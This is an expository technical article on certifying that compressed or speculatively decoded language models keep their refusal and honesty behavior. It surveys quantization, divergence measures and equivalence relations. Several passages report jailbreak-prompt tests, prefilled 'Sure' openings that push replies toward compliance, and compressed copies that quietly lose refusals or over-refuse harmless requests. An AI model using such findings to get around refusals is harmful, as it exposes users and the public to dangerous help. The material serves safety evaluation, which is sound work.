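# Certifying that a compressed language model keeps its safety behavior

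## Language models, compression and the safety behavior at stake

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, take up 326 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. People therefore compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some of the weights (pruning). The smaller copy usually scores nearly as well on standard tests, and it may fit on a laptop.

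Safety testing mostly happens before compression. A developer checks that the original model refuses dangerous requests, and then someone else, often a third party using a single command, makes the compressed copy that people run. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) writes that whether the copy still refuses the same requests is "taken on trust". Certifying the copy would mean stating which safety behavior it keeps, precisely enough for an outsider to check.

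### How a model writes a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. This is called autoregressive generation.

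The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁).

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "can't" 0.9 after "I", and "help" 0.95 after "I can't", its response opens with "I can't help" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51.

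The software can pick the next token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature usually sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, and *SpecTr* (2023) treats greedy decoding as the case of temperature zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) derives from the product above that sampling one token at a time from the unadjusted probabilities exactly reproduces the distribution over whole responses. Greedy decoding does not, and it can miss the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A, so its response has probability at most 0.30, while the best response starting with B has probability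 0.36.

Any claim about safety depends on the decoding method. If "Sorry" has probability 0.9 as the first token and "Sure" has 0.01, greedy decoding never produces "Sure" first, while sampling does so about once in a hundred attempts. But greedy decoding is unstable when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because a tiny numerical change can change which one is chosen and therefore the rest of the response. Kaya compared 8-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals under greedy decoding, with the first eight tokens of each reply supplied in advance. The copies predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals' token for token.

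Once two models have written different tokens, they are continuing different texts, which makes them hard to compare step by step. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by having both models score the same fixed text, position by position. The term comes from training, where a model learns to predict each token of a given text from the true tokens before it rather than from its own guesses, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use this method to compare models on the answer options of multiple-choice questions. It takes little compute and isolates the effect of compression at each position. But it only examines prefixes that somebody has supplied, so it does not show how a compressed model continues after its own first odd token, or how small per-token differences add up over a long output.

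### What compression does to the weights

Quantization moves each weight to a nearby value on a coarse grid. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a simple scheme called Q4_0, which groups weights into blocks of 32 that share one scale, s. It stores each weight in four bits, as one of the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block, ignoring sign, is −0.8, then s is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. Dividing another weight in that block, 0.237, by s gives 2.37, which rounds to 2, and the file stores the 2. When the model runs, the software multiplies 2 by s and gets 0.2, which differs from the original weight by 0.037.

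Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, here 0.05, except for weights just under +0.8, which are above the grid's highest value and are rounded down to it, 0.7. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the error's variance to about a quarter.

GPTQ and AWQ are more careful ways of rounding. GPTQ, developed by Frantar and colleagues, rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to cancel part of the error. The aim is to find the rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original layer and X is the layer's input on a small sample of text. AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded a model with 6.7 billion weights to 3 bits, but kept the 1% of weights that multiply the largest inputs at 16 bits. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how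 badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 23.5 to 11.4, compared with 10.9 for the original model. AWQ gets most of that benefit while storing all the weights in the same format, by scaling the important weights up before rounding so that the error is smaller relative to them.

GGUF is a file format that the program llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary computers. The weights in a GGUF file can be rounded using any of a dozen or more schemes, from about 2 to 8 bits per weight, so "the 4-bit version" of a model can refer to several different copies.

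Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one, so Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, rather than by its size alone, and remove the lowest scorers. With half its weights removed, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 averaged 67.0% on seven standard tasks, compared with 67.1% before pruning. The 7-billion-weight version dropped from 59.7% to 56.2%.

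KV-cache quantization rounds the intermediate results that a model stores while generating text, and leaves the weights unchanged. The model keeps these results, called "keys" and "values", for every token in the prefix so that it need not recompute them at each step. For long texts this cache grows very large. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that round it to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer, and *KIVI* (2024) goes down to 2. The rounding error arises during generation and depends on the text so far, so two systems with identical weight files can still give different next-token distributions.

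### Refusal and honesty as behavior

A model's behavior counts as refusal when a user makes a harmful request and the model does not supply what they asked for. A reply can open with an apology and still give the instructions, so Kaya has a judge read the whole reply and decide whether its content does what the user asked.

Honesty is harder to observe. Roughly, an honest model asserts what its training gives it reason to treat as true and admits when it does not know. Tests usually score truthfulness, meaning whether the answer is correct. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions where popular misconceptions invite a false answer. A compressed model that has lost a fact may answer wrongly without being any less honest, so a truthfulness score alone cannot distinguish lost knowledge from reduced honesty.

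Both behaviors depend on the same weights that store knowledge of grammar and geography, so compression cannot skip them. Developers train a model on examples and ratings of good responses, which adjusts those weights until a dangerous request makes the tokens of a refusal likely. Kaya draws on earlier findings that refusal depends heavily on a reply's first few tokens, and that a single direction in the model's internal activations carries refusal. Rounding changes nearly every weight in the layers it is applied to, including whichever ones produce that direction.

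The compression methods above aim to keep errors small in each layer's output or in the weights, and none aims to preserve refusal. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that such error measures don't show when behavior changes. Kadadekar found quantized copies whose refusal rate had fallen by 12 to 68 percentage points while their quality scores held steady. One possible explanation is that any disturbance can weaken refusal; *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that even generic noise in the weights may degrade it.

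In two of the three small models Kaya tested, 4-bit rounding changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, produced changes that averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed compliance almost in proportion. Kaya did not test larger models, but if these results hold for them, the size of the rounding error is a poor predictor of how rounding changes refusal.

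### Measuring the distance between two models

Comparing a compressed model with its original means comparing probabilities. Write p for the distribution of the original and q for that of the compressed model. Suppose that after some harmful prompt only three first tokens are possible:

| First token | p (original) | q (compressed) | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| "I" | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
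| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.00 |

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.03. It is also the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event. Here the event with the largest difference is "Sure", whose probability rose by 0.03.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, averages the logarithm of a ratio. Forward KL averages log(p/q) over outputs of the original:

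0.90 × ln(0.90/0.88) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.08) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.04) ≈ 0.017 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over outputs of the compressed model and comes to about 0.026 nats. The two differ because they weight the same tokens differently. "Sure" counts for 1% of the forward average and 4% of the reverse one. In an extreme case, where the original never writes "Sure" at all and the compressed model sometimes does, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL stays finite. Dutta and colleagues report the forward direction, so anyone reading a "KL divergence" for a compressed model should check which one it is.

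A likelihood-ratio bound states that q(y) ≤ c × p(y) for every output y, where c is a stated number. In the example, the smallest c that works is 4. The same bound also holds for any set of outputs. If the original model produces something harmful once in a million responses, and the bound holds for whole responses with c = 4, the compressed model produces it at most four times in a million. A TV of 0.03 over whole responses would allow the compressed model to produce that same harmful output in about 3% of responses.

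TV and KL are connected by Pinsker's inequality,

TV ≤ √(KL/2),

with KL in nats. Either direction of KL will do, since TV is the same both ways. For the example the forward KL gives a ceiling of √(0.017/2) ≈ 0.09, about three times the true value of 0.03. Above 2 nats the ceiling exceeds 1, which is no information, as no TV can be larger than 1. All these quantities apply equally to one next-token distribution and to the distribution over complete responses, and the numbers can be very different, so a claim has to state which it means.

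### Tests, guarantees and proofs

A test runs both models on some prompts, and strictly, its result applies only to those prompts. Even on those, models with equal scores can differ on many individual prompts. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, show that if two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

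A statistical guarantee extends the result to prompts that were not tested. It requires a stated source from which the test prompts are randomly drawn, a tolerance, and a confidence level. A typical guarantee would be that, with 95% confidence, the compressed model's refusal rate on prompts from this source is at most 5 percentage points lower than the original model's. The guarantee can be wrong, and it does not cover prompts from other sources.

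Kaya's results show how much that last restriction can matter. Kaya counted two models as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their rates lay within ±5 points. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, met this standard on 562 harmful requests that came with the start of a compliant reply, with an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 by an automated judge's labels. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around refusal, the model had to begin the reply itself, and the same copy complied 10.3 points less often than the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change may not be an improvement.

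A proof shows from the weights and the rules of arithmetic that something holds for every input in a defined set, so it needs no sampling or confidence level. The block of 32 weights above gives a very small example. If no weight ran off the grid, each has moved by at most 0.05, so for any 32 inputs between −1 and 1, the weighted sum the block computes cannot change by more than 32 × 0.05 = 1.6. This bound has to allow for every error pushing the same way. If the errors behave like independent random draws, spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the typical change is about 0.16 even with every input at full size, a tenth of the bound. For a real model, the proof would have to bound what the model will say, which depends on billions of weights in many layers.

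A developer's safety evidence, whether from tests or anything stronger, is about the original model p, but users of the compressed copy get their answers from q. The problem is to determine what relation must hold between the two models for the evidence about p to apply to q.

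## What a checkable claim has to state

"The compressed model is as safe as the original" can be true or false of the same prompt depending on what "as safe" means, so nobody can check the claim until the speaker defines it. For example, the original model might refuse a harmful prompt in 98% of sampled responses and the compressed model in 95%, with every other response giving harmful help. The refusal rates differ by three percentage points, but the compressed model gives harmful help two and a half times as often, in 5% of responses instead of 2%. With greedy decoding, both models may refuse every time.

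Wording this loose can already affect whether a model is independently evaluated. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute hosts online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model's scores on capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error", and there must be no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

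The Code does not specify which benchmarks to use or how large the margin should be. Compression rarely raises capability scores, so a copy that had lost some of its refusals would usually pass the benchmark condition. Only the condition about known differences and other reasonable grounds for concern would apply to the lost refusals, and a developer who never measured refusals might not know that any had been lost.

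### What has to be fixed

To be checkable, a claim that a compressed model keeps its safety behavior has to state the reference model, the prompts, the decoding settings, the oracle (the rule or judge that decides whether a response is harmful), the tolerance, the confidence, and the relation that should hold between the two models' outputs.

The claim has to specify the reference model's exact weight file and number format, since several versions of a model often circulate under one name. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) mentions a storage method that loses nothing relative to an 8-bit version of a model. If the developer ran the safety tests on the 16-bit version, somebody still has to compare the 8-bit version with the 16-bit one.

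The claim must state where its prompts come from and whether it covers all of them, most of them or their average. One bad prompt refutes a claim about all prompts but may barely change an average. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) define an intermediate standard, under which the original and compressed networks must agree within a tolerance on at least a share γ of inputs. They point out that two compressed networks can both fail an "every input" standard even though one exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. They study small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, where the inputs are lists of numbers, so they can measure a share of inputs as a volume. Prompts have no natural volume, so a claim about "most prompts" has no meaning unless it specifies a prompt distribution.

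The 98% and 95% in the example apply only when outputs are sampled, and even then the decoding settings can create or remove a difference. Helcig and colleagues report that the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open models, are a temperature of 0.7 and sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens. If "Sure" ranks 21st in the original and 20th in the copy, then under those settings the original never produces it and the copy sometimes does, even if its probability is almost the same in both.

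The refusal rates also depend on the oracle, since an apology can precede harmful instructions, so both models need the same one.

The tolerance needs a number and a scale, such as a difference in percentage points or a ratio, and evaluators should choose both before seeing the results. A rise of three percentage points in harmful responses is within a margin of five points but exceeds a margin of two. Rises from 2% to 5% and from 40% to 43% are both three points, but the first multiplies the rate by 2.5 and the second by less than 1.1.

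Confidence here means how reliable the testing procedure is. At 95% confidence, the procedure would pass a model that is outside the tolerance at most 5% of the time. Other papers use the word differently, so "equivalent with 95% confidence" could mean three unrelated things. Li and colleagues call γ, their share of inputs, a confidence level. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses "confidence" for the probability a network assigns to its own answer.

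The stated confidence can also be wrong if the developer tests many copies and releases one that passes. Suppose 20 compressed copies all lie just outside the tolerance, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck on its own fresh set of prompts. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) derives a guarantee that holds for all candidate models at once, so it stays valid when the developer uses the certification data to choose among them.

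### Six relations between the outputs

Finally, the claim has to state the relation between the two models. Definitions used to verify small neural networks carry over to language models if the input is a prefix and the output is the next-token distribution. The six relations below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest. To judge the example under each, suppose that a first token of "Sorry" always leads to a refusal, a first token of "Sure" always leads to harmful help, and the two models continue with identical probabilities after either word.

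Exact equality requires the same probability for every token t after every prefix h:

q(t | h) = p(t | h).

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls this strict equivalence and says it is often too strong a requirement. The example fails it because the two values, 0.95 and 0.98, differ.

Top-1 equivalence requires only that the most probable token be the same after every prefix:

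argmax q(· | h) = argmax p(· | h),

where argmax picks out the token with the highest probability. The example passes, because "Sorry" comes top in both models and nothing differs afterwards. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, consider this definition especially useful for networks that choose among classes, and a language model under greedy decoding does just that at each step. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls agreement on every possible input "highly unlikely in practice" for image classifiers, and suggests asking for it only on a finite set of images, or on images similar to those.

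Token-level closeness allows the probabilities to move a little after each prefix:

TV(p(· | h), q(· | h)) ≤ ε.

In the example, the total variation after the prompt is 0.03, which passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.01. This test is a version of what the verification literature calls ε-equivalence, ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every input x, where f and f′ are the two networks and the bars stand for a measure of distance. Eleftheriadis and colleagues allow three measures. One is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. Another is the largest change in any single output, which can be small even when the total variation is large. If p gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.001 each, and q doubles the probability of half of them and gives the rest zero, no token's probability changes by more than 0.001, but the total variation is 0.5.

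It is computationally hard to decide whether either equivalence holds for every input, even in simple networks. A test can instead average the token-level overlap over a sample of prefixes, as Helcig and colleagues do with their expected acceptance rate, but this supports a weaker claim.

Response-level closeness applies the same distance to complete responses to a prompt x:

TV(p(· | x), q(· | x)) ≤ ε.

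The example again gives 0.03, because the models differ only in the first token. Without that simplification, refusal rates of 98% and 95% show only that the response-level distance is at least 0.03. It could be as high as 1 if the two models always refuse in different words.

The last two relations ignore wording and need an oracle. Write H for the set of responses that the oracle calls harmful. A per-prompt limit requires that on no prompt does the chance of a harmful response rise by more than a margin m:

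q(H | x) ≤ p(H | x) + m, for every prompt x.

The example passes with m at five points and fails with m at two. An average limit requires that the rate of harmful responses not rise over the whole prompt distribution:

average of q(H | x) ≤ average of p(H | x).

The result on one prompt is not enough to determine whether the compressed model passes. If the example is one of ten equally likely prompts, and the harmful rate on each of the other nine falls by 0.5 points, the average falls by 0.15 points and the model passes.

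### Which relations imply which

Exact equality implies the other five, but top-1 equivalence and token-level closeness do not imply each other. If the probability of "Sorry" drops from 0.98 to 0.51, it is still the top token, but the total variation is 0.47. If two tokens have probabilities 0.50 and 0.49 in the original and 0.49 and 0.50 in the copy, the total variation is only 0.01, but the top token has changed.

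Near-ties like this are one reason top-1 equivalence is hard to satisfy. Teuber and colleagues (2024) write that proving it over large parts of the input space is typically impossible, because pruning invariably changes a network's behavior. They propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top answer only where the original gives some answer a probability of at least δ. For a language model, this version follows from token-level closeness if δ is high enough. With ε = 0.03, compression can take at most 0.03 from the top token's probability and add at most 0.03 to a rival's, so it can close a gap of at most 0.06. A token with a probability above 0.53 leads every rival by more than that. In general, token-level closeness at ε guarantees δ-Top-1 equivalence for every δ above ½ + ε. This guarantee does not cover near-ties, where greedy decoding is unstable.

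A limit on how much two models differ at each token implies only a looser limit on how much they differ over a whole response. Suppose that at every step the compressed model has a 1% chance of writing a token that the original never writes, but otherwise matches it. The total variation distance between their next-token distributions is 0.01 after every prefix. But a response of 100 tokens contains the new token with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the response-level distance is about 0.63. A token-level tolerance that looks strict may therefore allow almost any change in long responses.

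Response-level closeness does not imply token-level closeness either. Suppose both models open with "Sure" in 1% of responses, and the original then refuses while the copy gives the instructions. The response-level distance is only 0.01, but the next-token distributions after "Sure" may not overlap at all. A user who can write the opening of the reply can make it start with "Sure" every time, and some of Kaya's test requests came with such an opening. If the claim treats each prompt with a supplied opening as a separate prompt, response-level closeness does imply token-level closeness at the same ε, because the next token is part of the response. Response-level closeness is then the stricter requirement.

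Response-level closeness at ε implies a per-prompt limit with m = ε, because H is an event and total variation bounds the change in the probability of any event. The converse does not hold, because a copy that rewords all its refusals but complies exactly as often as before has a response-level distance close to 1 and no rise in harm.

If the harmful rate can rise by at most m on each prompt, the average cannot rise by more than m. This rules out any rise in the average only if m is zero. A limit on the average does not protect individual prompts, and a user who finds a prompt where the rate has risen can send that prompt every time. For example, if the rate rises by 30 points on one prompt in ten and falls by 4 points on the other nine, the average still falls by 0.6 points.

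Whether top-1 equivalence limits harm depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the two models give identical responses, so both harm limits hold even with a margin of zero. Under sampling, neither limit is guaranteed, because the drop in the top token's probability from 0.98 to 0.51 could raise the harmful rate from 2% to as much as 49%.

People also make compressed copies from other compressed copies. Exact equality and top-1 equivalence hold across any number of steps, but Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalences need not be transitive. If an 8-bit copy is within 0.03 of the original, and a 4-bit copy is within 0.03 of the 8-bit one, the 4-bit copy may be as much as 0.06 from the original. Per-prompt margins add up in the same way.

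### Equivalence, refinement and the original's faults

All six properties are relational, meaning they compare two programs run on the same input. "The compressed model complies with at most 5% of these requests" is not relational, because checking it requires only the compressed model. Checking a relational claim requires access to both models, but the claim can be easier to specify. Teuber and colleagues observe in the 2024 paper that specifying what a network is supposed to do is difficult, while formalizing equivalence to an older network is comparatively easy. Exact equality, top-1 equivalence and both kinds of closeness need no definition of harm.

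Programmers faced a similar problem with compilers, which translate the code people write into code a machine can run. Engineers may prove that the written program is safe, but the translated program controls the aircraft. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, classifies the guarantees a compiler could offer. Under equivalence, the two programs have the same possible behaviors. Under refinement, the translated program may lose some of the written program's possible behaviors but may not add new ones. Leroy needs this freedom because the C language leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, and a compiler picks one. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) writes equivalence as B(P₁) = B(P₂) and refinement as B(P₁) ⊇ B(P₂), where P₁ is the written program, P₂ is its translation, and B(P) is the set of possible behaviors of a program P.

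Refinement in this form is useless for a language model under ordinary sampling. The model's last step gives every token a nonzero probability, so any two models with the same vocabulary can produce the same texts, and the inclusion always holds. A useful version has to compare probabilities, as the likelihood-ratio bound q(y | x) ≤ c × p(y | x) does for each response y. With c = 1, the two models must give every response the same probability, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The example needs c = 2.5.

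Leroy also defines a weaker guarantee called preservation of a specification: if the written program meets a stated requirement, so does the translated one. If the requirement is to print a prime number, a program that prints 7 may be translated into one that prints 11. The harm limits are probabilistic versions of this guarantee, with "not harmful" as the requirement, and they forbid only changes for the worse. Leroy points out that changing the requirement may mean redoing the proof, and the harm limits share this drawback. If a developer adds a new category of forbidden request, earlier results about H do not cover it. Response-level closeness would cover it, because it bounds the change in probability of every event at once.

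Another weakness of one-sided limits is that a copy that refuses everything passes both of them. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B would pass on the jailbreak prompts, even though it also refused more harmless requests. To rule this out, a developer has to add a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

None of these relations shows that the compressed model is safe. If the original complies with a certain jailbreak 40% of the time, an exactly equal copy does too. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method that searches for quantized networks top-1 equivalent to the original, explicitly assumes that the original is safe. A conclusion about safety needs a premise about the original as well as one about the relation. If p(H | x) is at most 2% and compression raises it by at most 3 percentage points, then q(H | x) is at most 5%. The EU's Code requires both premises.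 Its reference model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that was on the market early enough can therefore qualify without having been assessed to the Code's own standard.

| Relation | The 98% and 95% prompt | What it also guarantees | What it leaves open |
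|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | Fails | All the relations below | Whether the original is safe |
| Top-1 equivalence | Passes | Identical greedy responses | Harm that appears under sampling |
| Token-level closeness | Passes at ε = 0.05, fails at 0.01 | Response-level closeness, with a tolerance that grows with length | The top token at near-ties |
| Response-level closeness | Passes at ε = 0.05, fails at 0.01 | A per-prompt limit with m = ε | Behavior after rare prefixes, unless they count as prompts |
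| Per-prompt limit | Passes at m = 5 points, fails at 2 | An average rise of at most m | Wording, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Average limit | Depends on the other prompts | None of the relations above | Large rises on some prompts |

Supporters of exact preservation want the compressed model to reproduce the original's output distribution, so that all the evidence about the original carries over. Supporters of statistical closeness accept a small measured distance between the two distributions, because it limits how much any behavior can change, including behaviors nobody thought to test. A third group would let the wording change freely and limit only the rates of named behaviors, such as complying with harmful requests. Those who favor proof from the weights may choose any of these relations, but want to prove it mathematically for every input in a defined set instead of estimating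 it from samples.

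## The case for exact preservation by speculative decoding and lossless storage

A developer who has tested a model for refusals, honesty and dangerous knowledge would like the results to apply to a more efficient way of running it. They do apply if the more efficient system gives every response exactly the same probability as the original does. Every behavior then occurs at the same rate in both systems on every prompt, whether or not the developer measured it, so the developer doesn't have to choose an oracle, a tolerance or a prompt distribution to compare them.

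Supporters of exact preservation argue that a more efficient system inherits the original model's safety evidence only if its output distribution is provably the same. Even a small total variation between the two distributions can allow a rare harmful response to become common, and a test will miss the change unless its prompts elicit that response. Two techniques preserve the distribution exactly, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Speculative decoding makes the original faster to run, and lossless storage makes it smaller to store.

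### How speculative decoding works

A large model generates text slowly because each new token takes a full pass through its weights. The hardware often spends most of that pass moving weights out of memory, which leaves computing power unused, so scoring five positions of an existing text can take about as long as scoring one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) use this spare capacity in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small, fast model, called the draft, predicts the next few tokens, and the original model checks all the predictions in one pass. In this section, p is still the original's next-token distribution, but q is now the draft's.

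One round works like this:

1. The draft writes g tokens, sampling each one from q.
2. The original scores the drafted text in a single pass, which gives p at every drafted position and at the one after.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token t with probability min(1, p(t)/q(t)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.
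5. If it accepts all g tokens, it draws one more from p.

The tokens after a rejection have to go because they continue a text that no longer exists.

The distributions p and q are taken after the decoding settings are applied. Leviathan and colleagues treat temperature, a cutoff to the most probable tokens, and greedy decoding as adjustments to the probabilities, so the guarantee applies to the original at whichever settings the operator chose. Under greedy decoding, p puts all its probability on the original's most probable token. The software then keeps a drafted token only if it matches that token, so the output is the same text the original would have produced alone.

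### Why the output follows the original

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1):

| Token | p | q | Chance of acceptance | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "I" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

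The draft model generates "Sure" twice as often as the original would, so the software rejects half of those tokens. It accepts 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 of all drafted tokens and rejects 0.2. The positive part of p − q is (0.2, 0, 0), which rescales to (1, 0, 0), so every replacement is "Sorry". This raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.5 to 0.7, and the output distribution matches p.

The replacements must supply only the probability that the accepted tokens lack, so they can't be drawn from p itself. If they were, "Sure" would get another 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the replacements and end up at 0.24 instead of 0.2.

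The general proof is short. The draft writes t with probability q(t), and the software accepts it with probability min(1, p(t)/q(t)), so accepted drafts contribute

q(t) × min(1, p(t)/q(t)) = min(p(t), q(t)).

Let β be the sum of this over all tokens, which is the overall chance of acceptance. The positive part of p − q is p(t) − min(p(t), q(t)), and it sums to 1 − β. A rejection happens with probability 1 − β, so replacements contribute

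(1 − β) × (p(t) − min(p(t), q(t))) / (1 − β) = p(t) − min(p(t), q(t)).

The two contributions add up to p(t).

The same quantities give the acceptance rate. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus their difference, min(p, q) = (p + q − |p − q|)/2. Summing over all tokens gives

β = 1 − ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)| = 1 − TV(p, q).

In the example, the total variation (TV) is 0.2 and acceptance is 0.8. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, note that 1 − TV is the highest probability with which any procedure can make a draw from q agree with a draw from p. This is also why Helcig and colleagues use acceptance to score how faithful a compressed model is.

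Each new token follows p given the text so far, and a response's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. The whole response therefore follows the original model's distribution, and no error builds up as it gets longer. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* for outputs of any fixed length.

### What a bad draft costs

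Each pass of the original produces at least one token, either a replacement or the extra one at the end. It produces a second if the software accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. If every drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

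For a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is 3.36.

In practice, acceptance is not independent from token to token, because some stretches of text are easy to guess and others are hard. If the acceptance probability is 1 throughout half of the passes and 0.6 throughout the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the expected number of tokens per pass is (5 + 2.31)/2, or about 3.65. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, avoids assuming independence by multiplying the acceptance probabilities along each drafted text and then averaging the products. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected number of rejections in a response is the sum, over its positions, of the average total variation between draft and original, where the average is over prefixes that the original would write. In a simulated example with 50 tokens, this came to 16.41 rejections.

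The draft also takes time. If one step of the draft takes a fraction c of the time of one pass of the original, generation speeds up by a factor of

(1 − a^(g+1)) / ((1 − a)(gc + 1)).

Leviathan and colleagues tested this on translation with T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights. With a 77-million-weight draft model, the software accepted 62% of drafted tokens, and sampling ran 2.6 times as fast. An 800-million-weight draft model raised acceptance to 71%, but it ran so much more slowly that the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

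None of this affects what the system writes. In an extreme case, the original opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and the draft does the reverse. The draft proposes "Sure" in 99% of attempts, and the software accepts it with probability 0.01/0.99, so "Sure" opens 1% of responses, exactly as it would without the draft. Because the software accepts only 2% of the draft's proposals, the system gets barely more than one token from each pass and may well run slower than the original alone.

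A developer can therefore retrain or replace the draft model without repeating any safety tests. Sharma trains draft models on a measure derived from the number of tokens accepted. When this method was used to improve an existing draft model, Sharma reports, runs of accepted tokens were 9.8% longer than with the usual training method.

The draft can also be a compressed copy of the original, since Leviathan and colleagues say the guarantee holds for any draft "without restriction". A copy that has lost its refusals would do no harm in this role, but it might not be the fastest choice. If reading weights takes all the time, a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs at least a quarter of the original's time for each token. With c = 0.25, g = 4 and an acceptance of 97%, the formula gives a speedup of about 2.4. A much smaller model with c = 0.02 and an acceptance of only 80% gives 3.1. The 4-bit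 copy also increases the memory needed for weights by a quarter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured safety under the exact acceptance rule. They paired Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with a 0.6-billion-weight draft model from the same family. On 200 jailbreak prompts, the large model alone resisted 89.5% of attacks and the draft model alone resisted 19.5%. The pair resisted slightly more than the large model alone but ran only 1.05 times as fast, compared with 1.81 times on school math problems. The speedup was probably smaller on jailbreak prompts because the draft model often proposed compliant tokens where the large model would refuse, and the software rejected them.

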